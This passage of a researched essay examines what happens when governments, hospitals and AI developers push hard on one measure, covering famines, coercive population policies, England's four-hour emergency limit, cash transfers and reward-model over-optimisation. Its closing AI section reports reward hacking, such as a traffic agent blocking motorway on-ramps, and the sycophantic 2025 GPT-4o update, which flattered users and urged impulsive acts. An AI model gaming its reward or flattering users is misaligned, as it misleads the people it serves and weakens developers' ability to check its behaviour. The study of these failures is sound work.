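The strength of the push still mattered because it removed the margin for error. With a quota of 56 tonnes instead of 106, the richer region in the earlier example would have kept 144 tonnes after the bad harvest. China ran the same rigid system with lower quotas after 1962 and had no further famine. Pushing hard on one target can leave a neglected good so close to its lower bound that an ordinary mistake becomes fatal.

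The next table compares the campaigns on the other suspected causes. It includes the eradication of smallpox, which was also a forceful campaign.

| Campaign | Force used on individuals | Mistaken belief | Response to bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Seizure of grain; limits on leaving the village | Harvests had multiplied; sparrows did only harm | Leaders punished people who reported it |
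| Romania's abortion ban | Examinations, taxes, prison | Women without legal abortion would accept larger families | The government kept the ban as deaths rose |
| India's sterilisation drive | Lost pay and benefits; police round-ups | More operations meant a successful population policy | The government censored the press |
| One-child policy | Fines, dismissal, forced abortion | Fertility would stay high without strict limits (disputed) | Demographers urged change for years before it came |
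| Smallpox eradication | Forced vaccination in some villages | Mass vaccination would be enough | Staff paid people to report cases and changed their method |

Coercion is directly harmful, since forced sterilisation is an injury whatever happens to the birth rate. It also makes other harms harder for a programme's managers to notice. When people can refuse, a programme that harms them too much loses participants, and its managers can see the numbers fall. Romanian women could not openly refuse, so they went to illegal abortionists, where the harm was harder to see.

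The evidence that leaders were unaware of the harm is stronger for China than for Romania. Romania's records show maternal deaths rising year after year, so its leaders could have known what the ban was doing. In China, Fan and colleagues found that provincial officials were giving more grain back to peasants in hard-hit provinces by 1959, but the central government did not take less grain from those provinces until 1961. In 1959 the central government exported a record 4.16 million tonnes of grain. The researchers infer that the provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not. However, central leaders who knew and did not care would have acted the same way, and at least one warning reached them. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine in July 1959, and Mao dismissed him.

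### Sen's argument about elections and the press

The economist Amartya Sen thought that both ignorance and indifference could be prevented. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he claimed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. His earlier book, *Poverty and Famines* (1981), argued that people usually starve because they lose the means to get food, not because a country runs out of it. The Chinese figures fit this, although people lost those means in a different way. In the Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen studied, labourers could not afford food, whereas in China the state had taken it.

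He argues that a free press alerts the government and the public to hunger early, and that elections give rulers a personal reason to act. Famines are also fairly cheap to stop, because they rarely affect more than a small share of the population. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed millions of people on public works, and their wages let them buy food. India had suffered repeated famines under British rule but had none on that scale after independence, while China had the largest in history.

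Critics reply that democracies have a more mixed record of preventing famine. *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (Rubin, 2009) examines food crises in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Defenders can answer that these crises killed far fewer people than China's famine or that the democracies were weak, but the claim that functioning democracies prevent famine can't be tested if every failure counts as evidence that a country wasn't a "functioning" democracy. China after 1962 is also a problem for anyone who thinks democracy is necessary, since its leaders avoided another famine without elections or a free press.

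Sen himself identified the most serious limitation. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was high enough above China's to produce about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had in total. Chronic hunger kills people a few at a time, so it gets little news coverage. Elections seem to protect people best against harms that are sudden, visible and widely shared.

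India's sterilisation drive took place while the country had no free press, and it ended after 21 months, once Indians could vote, whereas Romania's ban lasted 23 years. But Sweden, a democracy with a free press, sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure. Most were women, and officials had judged many of them unfit to be parents. The people sterilised were too few, and too little respected, to threaten a government in an election.

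### The campaigns that people forget

These cases are a poor sample of forceful campaigns because historians study them for the harm they did. If 20 governments push equally hard and four cause a disaster, a book about only those four would make disaster look certain.

The smallpox eradication campaign, by comparison, met its target and did far less harm than the disease. In 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified the campaign, smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. The official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), describes searches of more than 100 million Indian households for hidden cases. *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (Greenough, 1995) describes teams that broke into houses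 and vaccinated people by force. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, while the severe form of smallpox killed up to a third of the people who caught it.

India recorded its last local case of smallpox in May 1975, a month before the emergency began. Within about two years, one health campaign in India had ended smallpox there and another, the sterilisation drive, had turned parents away from vaccination. Both campaigns had quotas or deadlines, and both used force, although the sterilisation drive used it far more widely. But almost everybody benefited from the end of smallpox, including those who resisted vaccination, and being vaccinated took a few minutes and required them to give up little else they valued. The smallpox campaign also aimed to end the disease itself rather than reach a set number of vaccinations. When outbreaks continued in places with high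 vaccination rates, staff switched to finding each case and vaccinating the people around it. They offered rewards for reporting cases, and independent commissions checked each country before declaring it free of smallpox.

Adding successes alone does not correct the sample, because governments also hide disasters. China's leaders played down the famine's death toll, and demographers could not estimate it properly until the government released census data in the 1980s. A fair estimate of the risk would require listing forceful campaigns before looking at their results, including those that achieved little and harmed few people, which are the easiest to forget.

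## Cases where pushing on one measure improved others

Smallpox eradication helped almost everybody because being free of smallpox is good in itself. England's limit on how long patients spend in an emergency department probably saved lives, even though it seems a much worse target because leaving quickly is not why patients go to hospital.

### England's four-hour limit

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or send home 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 per cent in 2010. Managers who kept missing it risked their jobs. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, compared with the $140 or so it earned from an average patient. Most emergency departments employed people to warn doctors when a patient was close to the four-hour limit.

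In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 to study how the four-hour limit affected patients. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the ten minutes before the limit than in any other ten-minute period.

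Hospital staff seem to have rarely falsified times to produce that spike by 2011, although some ambulance services had falsified theirs. Invented times usually contain too many of certain final digits, and Gruber and colleagues estimate from the digits that staff miscoded less than 1 per cent of records. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points and were penalised, which they could have avoided by falsifying slightly more records.

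The researchers estimated when patients would have left without the limit. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of departures before three hours and after six hours and forty minutes, where they assumed the limit made no difference, and used the curve to fill in the period between. On average, patients in that period left 21 minutes sooner than the curve implied, and those who left within four hours only because of the limit left 59 minutes sooner.

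Measuring the effect on deaths is harder, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving them forward raises the death rate among people who leave in the fourth hour even if their care is exactly the same. An invented example shows how the researchers dealt with this. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then anyway, and that 2 per cent of them would have died within 30 days. The other 40 would have left later, and 4 per cent of them would have died. If the limit had no effect on anyone's health, the death rate in the fourth hour would be:

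0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 per cent

If the actual death rate is 2.4 per cent, the limit has reduced it by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. The real estimate was about the same size.

| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the limit |
|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes less (8 per cent) |
| Tests per patient | 4.6 per cent more |
| Chance of admission to a ward | 4.6 percentage points higher (12 per cent) |
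| Cost of care over 30 days | About 5 per cent higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14 per cent) |
| Deaths within a year | 3 per cent lower |

The effect looks much smaller after a year mainly because many more patients have died by then, so the same number of lives saved is being compared with a larger number of deaths. The researchers estimate the cost at about $43,000 for each extra year of life.

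The limit distorted medical decisions, as critics had said. Doctors admitted more people, and the extra admissions involved so little treatment that most probably served only to meet the limit. These admissions do not seem to explain the lives saved. Patients with the most dangerous conditions had the largest reductions in waiting and in deaths, but were no more likely than others to be admitted because of the limit. On days when wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, yet the fall in deaths was about the same. In a VoxEU column, the researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are not causal, but they think the evidence strongly favours shorter waits as the explanation.

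The estimate is reliable only if the patients doctors hurried were similar to those they left waiting. If doctors had hurried healthier patients, some of the apparent fall in deaths would reflect those patients' better health. The two groups were similar in age and predicted risk of death. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. Doctors also had little choice about whom to hurry, since only three or four patients in a typical department were approaching the limit at any time.

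More seriously, the method can't detect harm to people far from the limit, such as patients already on a ward whose nurses had to care for the extra admissions. Doctors did shift their attention from some new arrivals to patients who were about to exceed four hours. The researchers found this only among arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours and so were already included in the estimate.

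Other studies link shorter waits to survival. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million English patients that found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival. Aged Care Insite reported that overall mortality fell 13 per cent at Australian hospitals that had adopted a four-hour rule. Both results are weaker evidence, because patients who wait longer differ from those who don't, and hospitals that adopt a rule may be improving in other ways.

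### The same limit at Stafford Hospital

Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, worked under the same limit during one of the worst scandals in the health service's history. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) describes what patients and relatives saw between 2005 and 2009. Staff left patients in soiled sheets for long periods. They put meals out of reach, then took them away untouched. Some families washed patients themselves because they feared nobody else would.

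In the emergency department, one doctor saw nurses come out of meetings in tears several times a week, after managers told them they could lose their jobs if patients stayed too long. Senior nurses pressed junior doctors to discharge patients who had been there for almost four hours. The inquiry also heard persuasive evidence of attempts to fabricate records. Its chairman, Robert Francis, concluded that under this pressure staff made decisions that "had nothing to do with patient welfare".

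The new government that took office in May 2010 blamed the targets. Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010) records a statement to the House of Commons that "politically motivated process targets" had undermined safety at the hospital, and a promise to scrap them. Francis's second report, *The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), put the primary blame on the hospital's board, which had tolerated poor care and failed to listen to patients and staff. It attributed this failure partly to the board's focus on waiting targets, balancing its budget and winning "foundation trust" status, which gives a hospital more independence.

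Budget cuts probably did more harm than the four-hour limit. The board had to find £10 million of savings at the end of 2006–07, and it did so partly by cutting staff. A later review found that the hospital was already short of nurses at the time. The emergency department had only two consultants (senior doctors) from October 2006 until March 2008, and an outside expert later recommended six. Much of the worst neglect was on the wards, where the four-hour limit did not apply, although there was pressure there to free beds for emergency patients.

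Every English hospital faced the same limit, so the limit alone cannot explain why Stafford was so bad. This argument would be weaker if other hospitals were hiding similar neglect, but Francis declined to say whether Stafford was unique. A disaster at one hospital is still compatible with the national estimate, because one department getting much worse hardly changes an average over 184. The estimate also comes from later years, when the requirement had dropped to 95 per cent.

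A likely explanation for both results is that a deadline helps where staff have enough spare time to work faster, and does harm where they have none, as at Stafford, because hurrying one patient then means abandoning another. Gruber and colleagues lacked the detailed staffing records needed to test this nationally.

### Where the target stands in 2026

The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (September 2026) reports that the official standard is still for 95 per cent of visits to take no more than four hours, but that the health service last met it in 2013–14. The share of visits within four hours fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9 per cent by 2025–26. The latest interim goal is 85 per cent by 2028–29.

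The share of patients who spend 12 hours or more in an emergency department has tripled since before the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. These patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who spend two hours there, though part of that difference must come from how ill they were on arrival. Church (2026) reports in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October 2026.

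The auditors suspect that full wards are holding departments back, because extra staff and money have brought only modest gains. A doctor cannot admit a patient within four hours if there is no bed. The limit also gives a hospital no reason to speed up care for anyone who has already waited more than four hours, so it may do little for the patients who now wait longest. The 14 per cent reduction in deaths comes from a period when most hospitals were close to the target, so the same rule may not have the same effect today.

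### Fewer parasites, more schooling

Hookworm is an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia and leaves children tired. Around 1910, a commission funded by the Rockefeller family found it in 40 per cent of school-aged children in the American South, and paid for treatment and health education across the region. The campaign targeted infection, and nobody rewarded its staff for sending children to school.

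*Disease and development* (Bleakley, 2007) compared places where hookworm had been common with places where it had been rare. School enrolment, attendance and literacy rose more where there had been more infection to cure. Adults had seldom carried the parasite, and their literacy and occupations showed no similar change, which suggests that a general boom in the infected areas did not cause the gains. Children young enough to benefit also earned more as adults. *Disease and Development* (Bleakley, 2003) reports the same pattern in schooling for malaria. Bleakley (2010) extended the malaria work to Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and found higher adult incomes there too, but mixed results for years of schooling.

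The hookworm result has not held up well. Roodman (2017) repeated the analysis with census samples about a hundred times larger and found that schooling in the worst-infected areas had started to catch up before the campaign began. Incomes were also catching up early, and there was no convincing sign that they did so faster once treated children reached adulthood. The campaign may still have helped, but areas that were already catching up would have appeared to benefit from it even if it had no effect.

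Experiments avoid this problem. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that published Roodman's critique, had relied more on research in western Kenya, where some schools began deworming their pupils earlier than others. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021) found that people with two or three extra years of treatment in childhood earned about 13 per cent more per hour some 20 years later. But reviews that combine many deworming trials have found little average effect on children's weight or school performance. If the gain in earnings is real, nobody has clearly shown what caused it.

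### Longer lives without higher incomes

Even if healthier children become better-paid adults, a country's average income may not rise. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) tested this using the new drugs, vaccines and insecticides that spread around the world from the 1940s. Countries that had lost many people to the diseases these prevented had more to gain, whatever their economic policies. They used each country's earlier death rates from these diseases to predict how much its life expectancy would increase, then checked whether countries with larger predicted increases became richer.

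A 1 per cent increase in life expectancy raised the population by 1.7 to 2 per cent, while total output rose by much less. There was no evidence that income per head rose, and the central estimates suggested that it fell.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose land and machinery are fixed, and output depends on the number of people and how productive each one is:

output = (people × productivity)^0.6

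If life expectancy rises by 10 per cent and the population by 20 per cent, output rises by about 12 per cent, so output per head falls by about 7 per cent. Better health would have to make each person about 13 per cent more productive to keep output per head unchanged. Over a longer period, people can build more machinery and have fewer children, which reduces the fall in output per head.

Bloom, Canning and Fink (2014) objected that countries with poor health in 1940 might have grown slowly afterwards because of that poor health. When they allowed for each country's initial life expectancy, the negative effect disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson replied in the same year with data going back to 1900 and again found no positive effect. The dispute is hard to settle because the countries with the lowest life expectancy in 1940 mostly gained the most, which makes it difficult to separate the effect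 of poor initial health from that of the later gains. Cervellati and Sunde (2011) partly reconcile the two sides, finding that longer lives raised income per head only in countries where birth rates were already falling.

This is also compatible with gains from treating hookworm. Hookworm weakens many people but kills few, so curing it makes workers more productive without adding many more of them, whereas controlling a deadly disease raises both productivity and the number of workers.

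The result is weaker evidence of a conflict between health and income than it first appears. A child who survives and grows up poor lowers average income, but may not make anyone else poorer. Income per head can therefore fall as health improves, even while most families are better off.

### Cash in Kenya and the United States

Giving people money tests the link between income and health more directly. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya, in an experiment across 653 villages. The payment was worth roughly three-quarters of such a household's annual spending, and recipients could use it however they liked.

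Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, collected records of more than 100,000 births in the area. They found that infant mortality fell by 48 per cent and deaths before the age of five by 45 per cent. Hospital births rose by 45 per cent, children ate better, and women worked about half as much in the three months before and after giving birth. The gains were largest among the poorest households, families who received the money around the time of a birth, and those living near a clinic with a doctor. Death rates largely returned to their previous level once the payments stopped.

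A fall of nearly half in infant deaths is surprisingly large for a single payment, and such deaths are rare enough that the true effect could be a good deal smaller. But the details make sense, because Kenyan families living near a doctor could get useful care, unlike many of the women whom India paid to give birth in clinics.

American trials have been much less encouraging. Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month from soon after their child's birth, and gave $20 a month to another 600. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect at age four on the children's language, self-control, behaviour problems or brain activity. Government payments during the pandemic went to both groups and may have hidden a small benefit.

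OpenResearch ran a larger programme in Texas and Illinois, which gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that stress and access to food improved in the first year, but the gains soon faded. Blood tests and surveys showed no improvement in physical health. The effect predicted by the ordinary correlation between income and health was far outside the range consistent with the data. That correlation must therefore come largely from something other than a few years of extra cash, such as schooling, childhood conditions or the effect of illness on earnings.

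The difference remains after adjusting for a dollar doing more for the poor by using the logarithm of income, as researchers do for the Preston curve. The next table shows the change in the logarithm of income multiplied by the number of years it lasted, using rough figures for the families' earlier incomes.

| Programme | Extra money as a share of yearly income or spending | Duration | Change in log income × years |
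|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 75 per cent | Equivalent to 1 year | 0.56 |
| Baby's First Years, to age four | 19 per cent | 4 years | 0.69 |
| OpenResearch | 38 per cent | 3 years | 0.97 |

The American families received more than the Kenyan ones on this measure, yet their health and their children's development barely changed. A better explanation is that the Kenyan money removed dangers such as giving birth far from a doctor or doing heavy work late in pregnancy. Public insurance pays for hospital births for most poor Americans, so there were fewer such dangers for extra cash to remove.

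The trials also measured different things. About five or six in every 1,000 American babies die in their first year, so Baby's First Years was far too small to detect even a halving of infant deaths. Cash could still save a few lives in the United States without changing average health or test results.

### When other goods follow

These cases suggest some conditions under which pushing on one measure improves others. The most important is that the target should cause the other goods instead of just accompanying them. Faster treatment keeps some emergency patients alive, but suppressing extra heartbeats did not repair patients' hearts.

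Pushing on one measure is also more likely to improve others when people start far below sufficiency, the point at which they have enough of the targeted good to avoid serious harm. The Kenyan trial fits this pattern best because its gains were concentrated among the poorest.

Finally, the people doing the work need to care about what the target leaves out. The teacher from the earlier example, who has 40 hours to divide and whose pupils gain 2√(t₁t₂), shows how much this matters. Suppose each hour on tested skills earns the teacher a reward of b, and the teacher values each unit of the pupils' gain at w. With *r* for the ratio b/w, the best division of time for the teacher produces:

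pupils' gain = 80 / √(4 + r²)

| Reward compared with concern for pupils (r) | Hours on untested skills | Pupils' gain |
|---|---|---|
| No reward (0) | 20 | 40 |
| Half as strong (0.5) | 15.1 | 38.8 |
| Equally strong (1) | 11.1 | 35.8 |
| Four times as strong (4) | 2.1 | 17.9 |

A reward half as strong as the teacher's own concern reduces the pupils' gain by only 3 per cent, while one four times as strong reduces it by more than half. Concern limits the damage, but an improvement also requires the reward to bring out extra effort or make the work more useful. Fear can have the same effect as a very large reward, and at Stafford even nurses who cared about their patients were afraid of losing their jobs.

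The table applies these conditions to cases from several fields.

| Case | Upstream cause? | Far below sufficiency? | Could those involved protect other goods? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour limit, national average | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Fewer deaths, at higher cost |
| Four-hour limit, Stafford | Yes | Partly | No; too few staff, and fear | Worse emergency care |
| Cash in Kenya | Yes, near a doctor | Yes | Yes; parents chose how to spend it | Fewer infant deaths |
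| Cash in the United States | Weakly | Mostly not | Yes; recipients chose how to spend it | Little lasting change |
| Teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh | Yes | Yes | Probably | Better results in unrewarded subjects |
| Payments for clinic births in India | Only in well-equipped clinics | Yes | Often not; too few staff | No clear fall in newborn deaths |
| Disease control after 1940 | Yes for survival; disputed for income | Yes | Yes | Longer lives, no clear rise in income per head |
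| Lower blood-pressure target (SPRINT) | Yes | No | Yes | Fewer deaths |

Several cases do not fit this pattern well. The SPRINT patients lived in a rich country and many were already taking blood pressure medicine, yet lowering their blood pressure further still saved lives. So people need not start far below sufficiency, unless we stretch that idea to include anyone who still has something to gain. Disease control after 1940 had nearly everything in its favour, but it did not clearly raise income per head. In Texas, the threat of a bad rating raised some pupils' later earnings, even though principals acted at least partly out of fear for their jobs.

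The first condition is the most useful but also the easiest to claim in hindsight. Before 2005, most experts would have called a clinic birth an upstream cause of newborn survival without specifying that the clinic had to be well equipped. Someone who already knew the results made the judgements in the table, so they cannot confirm the pattern. A fair test would have people rate new programmes on the same conditions before anyone has measured the programmes' effects.

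## What happens when AI systems are optimised for a single measure

AI researchers, unlike ministries, can start from the same model many times, push it towards one measure by known amounts, and check each result against another measure not used in training. Most of these experiments concern the quality of a model's answers or its success in a simulation, not people's health or happiness. But they show in detail how the link between two measures changes as pressure on one of them rises.

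### Training against a reward model

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Developers want to improve it further using human judgement, but people cannot read and rate millions of answers. So developers ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the scores relate to people's choices as follows:

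chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer A, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 per cent. The language model then repeatedly writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training therefore optimises the score, which is a proxy for what people would have preferred.

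The reward model learned from answers much like those the language model gave at the start, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain:

training goal = average score − β × distance from the starting model

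The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each of the trained model's answers has become, then averaging the results. If every answer is ten times more likely than before, the distance is about 2.3. A larger β penalises the same distance more heavily.

Developers can also apply pressure without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This moves the output a distance of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model, so researchers can set the pressure precisely by choosing n.

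### A score that keeps rising after quality falls

The standard measurement of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models for a small reward model's score and used the large reward model's score as an audit measure.

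The small model's score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the distance from the starting model. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted its path:

gain with best-of-n = d × (α − βd)

gain with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning is the repeated adjustment described above. In these formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β (different from the penalty's β) sets how strongly the improvement later reverses. The next table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

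| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. Going from a thousand answers to a million loses about a fifth of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers per question. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly gentle form of pressure. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each adjustment builds on the last.

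Gao and colleagues explain the curve with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Quality grows more slowly than the score from the start, which they attribute to lucky errors (the regressional type). They think quality later falls mainly because the answers have moved outside the range the reward model was trained on (the extremal type). For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping.

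Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, were less prone to this. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Neither could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

In their main set-up, the distance penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, the model's quality was the same with or without the penalty. They also derived, but did not test, that dividing the same total distance into k stages, and training a new reward model on fresh comparisons between stages, would add βd log k to the gain.

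The experiment cannot detect flaws that the large reward model shares with the small ones. It also leaves out the difference between what human raters choose and what they would want on reflection, so real over-optimisation could start earlier than these curves suggest.

### How far later work has changed the picture

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when another AI model judges the answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

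Over-optimisation is not inevitable, however. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross, with randomly generated goals and proxies. In 19.3 per cent of the tests, performance on the true goal first improved and then declined as the proxy was optimised harder. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the proxies and includes even tiny declines, so it does not estimate the risk in a real system. But the result contradicts the popular version of Goodhart's law, in which every measure fails once it becomes a target.

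Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a distance of K, the average gain cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1 per cent, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons, 4.5 with a million and 5.4 with 100 million. Each hundredfold increase in data adds only about 4.6 to the distance beyond which the feedback contains too little information to support further improvement.

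The researchers tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. As predicted, the peak gain grew with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, barely more than the 99.0 per cent explained by log M itself, but it fitted better than log M for larger proxies. On either fit, the gain grew far more slowly than the amount of data.

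This makes the 2022 result more useful, because developers can estimate where the peak is before they pass it. They can optimise harder as they learn more about what people want, though each further gain needs much more feedback. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by retraining a language model.

### When correlation guarantees an improvement

A correlation can guarantee a result when combined with a limit on how far behaviour changes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour from which training begins. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true goal across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that achieves the true goal less well than the base policy did.

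One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. A program that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic already on the motorway sped up but the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

Let P be the rise in the proxy and D the square root of the chi-squared distance, which is another measure of how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. With all gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove:

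true gain ≥ (P − D√(1 − r²)) / r

The successor to this work, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, finds the worst true goal that is still consistent with the correlation. This gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − P²)

The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and a rise in the proxy of one standard deviation in every row.

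| Chi-squared distance (D²) | True gain at least (2024 bound) | True gain at least (2026 bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 16 | −1.75 | −1.52 |

The same correlation and the same rise in the proxy can therefore guarantee a clear improvement or permit serious harm, depending on how much behaviour changed. Both bounds are positive exactly when P is greater than D√(1 − r²). This means P must be more than 0.6 times D when the correlation is 0.8, but only about 0.31 times D when it is 0.95. A negative bound means only that the correlation no longer rules out harm.

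The guarantee holds only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never did. The correlation gives no information about unseen behaviour, so a new kind of behaviour can do unlimited damage. The quality of teaching in Texan schools had always varied, but moving low scorers into special education to protect a rating was a response to the rating itself, so a correlation measured before the ratings existed could not have covered it.

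A penalty based on chi-squared distance discourages initially rare behaviour much more strongly than one based on KL distance. If drivers block on-ramps in 1 per cent of cases before training and 50 per cent after, the KL distance is 1.6 and the chi-squared distance is 24. If the initial rate were 0.01 per cent instead, the KL distance would be 3.9 and the chi-squared distance about 2,500.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. A program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin might slightly reduce each dose to save money. Each action would look almost normal, but the patient's blood sugar would drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as changes in its actions. The table shows scores on the true goal in four of their five tests, where higher (less negative) numbers are better.

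| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

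Without a penalty, optimising the proxy left the true goal far below its starting level in every task. With the chi-squared penalty, optimisation achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation, whose proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. A limit on distance can keep a neglected good from collapsing, but it doesn't show how to improve that good. For chatbots, where a single answer is the whole task, the two penalties constrain the same thing, and the small difference between them is within the noise.

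These figures are also somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true goal, which a developer who needs a proxy cannot do. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the setting with the best worst-case result. Their policies did better than the earlier method in the worst case, which they were trained for, and stayed competitive on the true goal. One version of their method assumes that the designer knows every feature that might matter. Its advantage shrank when the true goal included features missing from the proxy, so even a cautious optimiser depends on someone having listed the right goods.

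### A chatbot that pleased its users too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

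The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were a reasonable proxy because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

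OpenAI's own tests did not catch the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. The user trial could hardly have worked as an audit measure, because it tracked nearly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers.

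The sycophantic GPT‑4o update is a clear case of one aspect of a good answer rising while others fell, though OpenAI did not put extreme pressure on a single measure. It used several rewards, and changing their balance was enough. The company published no figures on how much each change contributed, so outsiders cannot check its explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what matters but is still a proxy and takes longer to measure.

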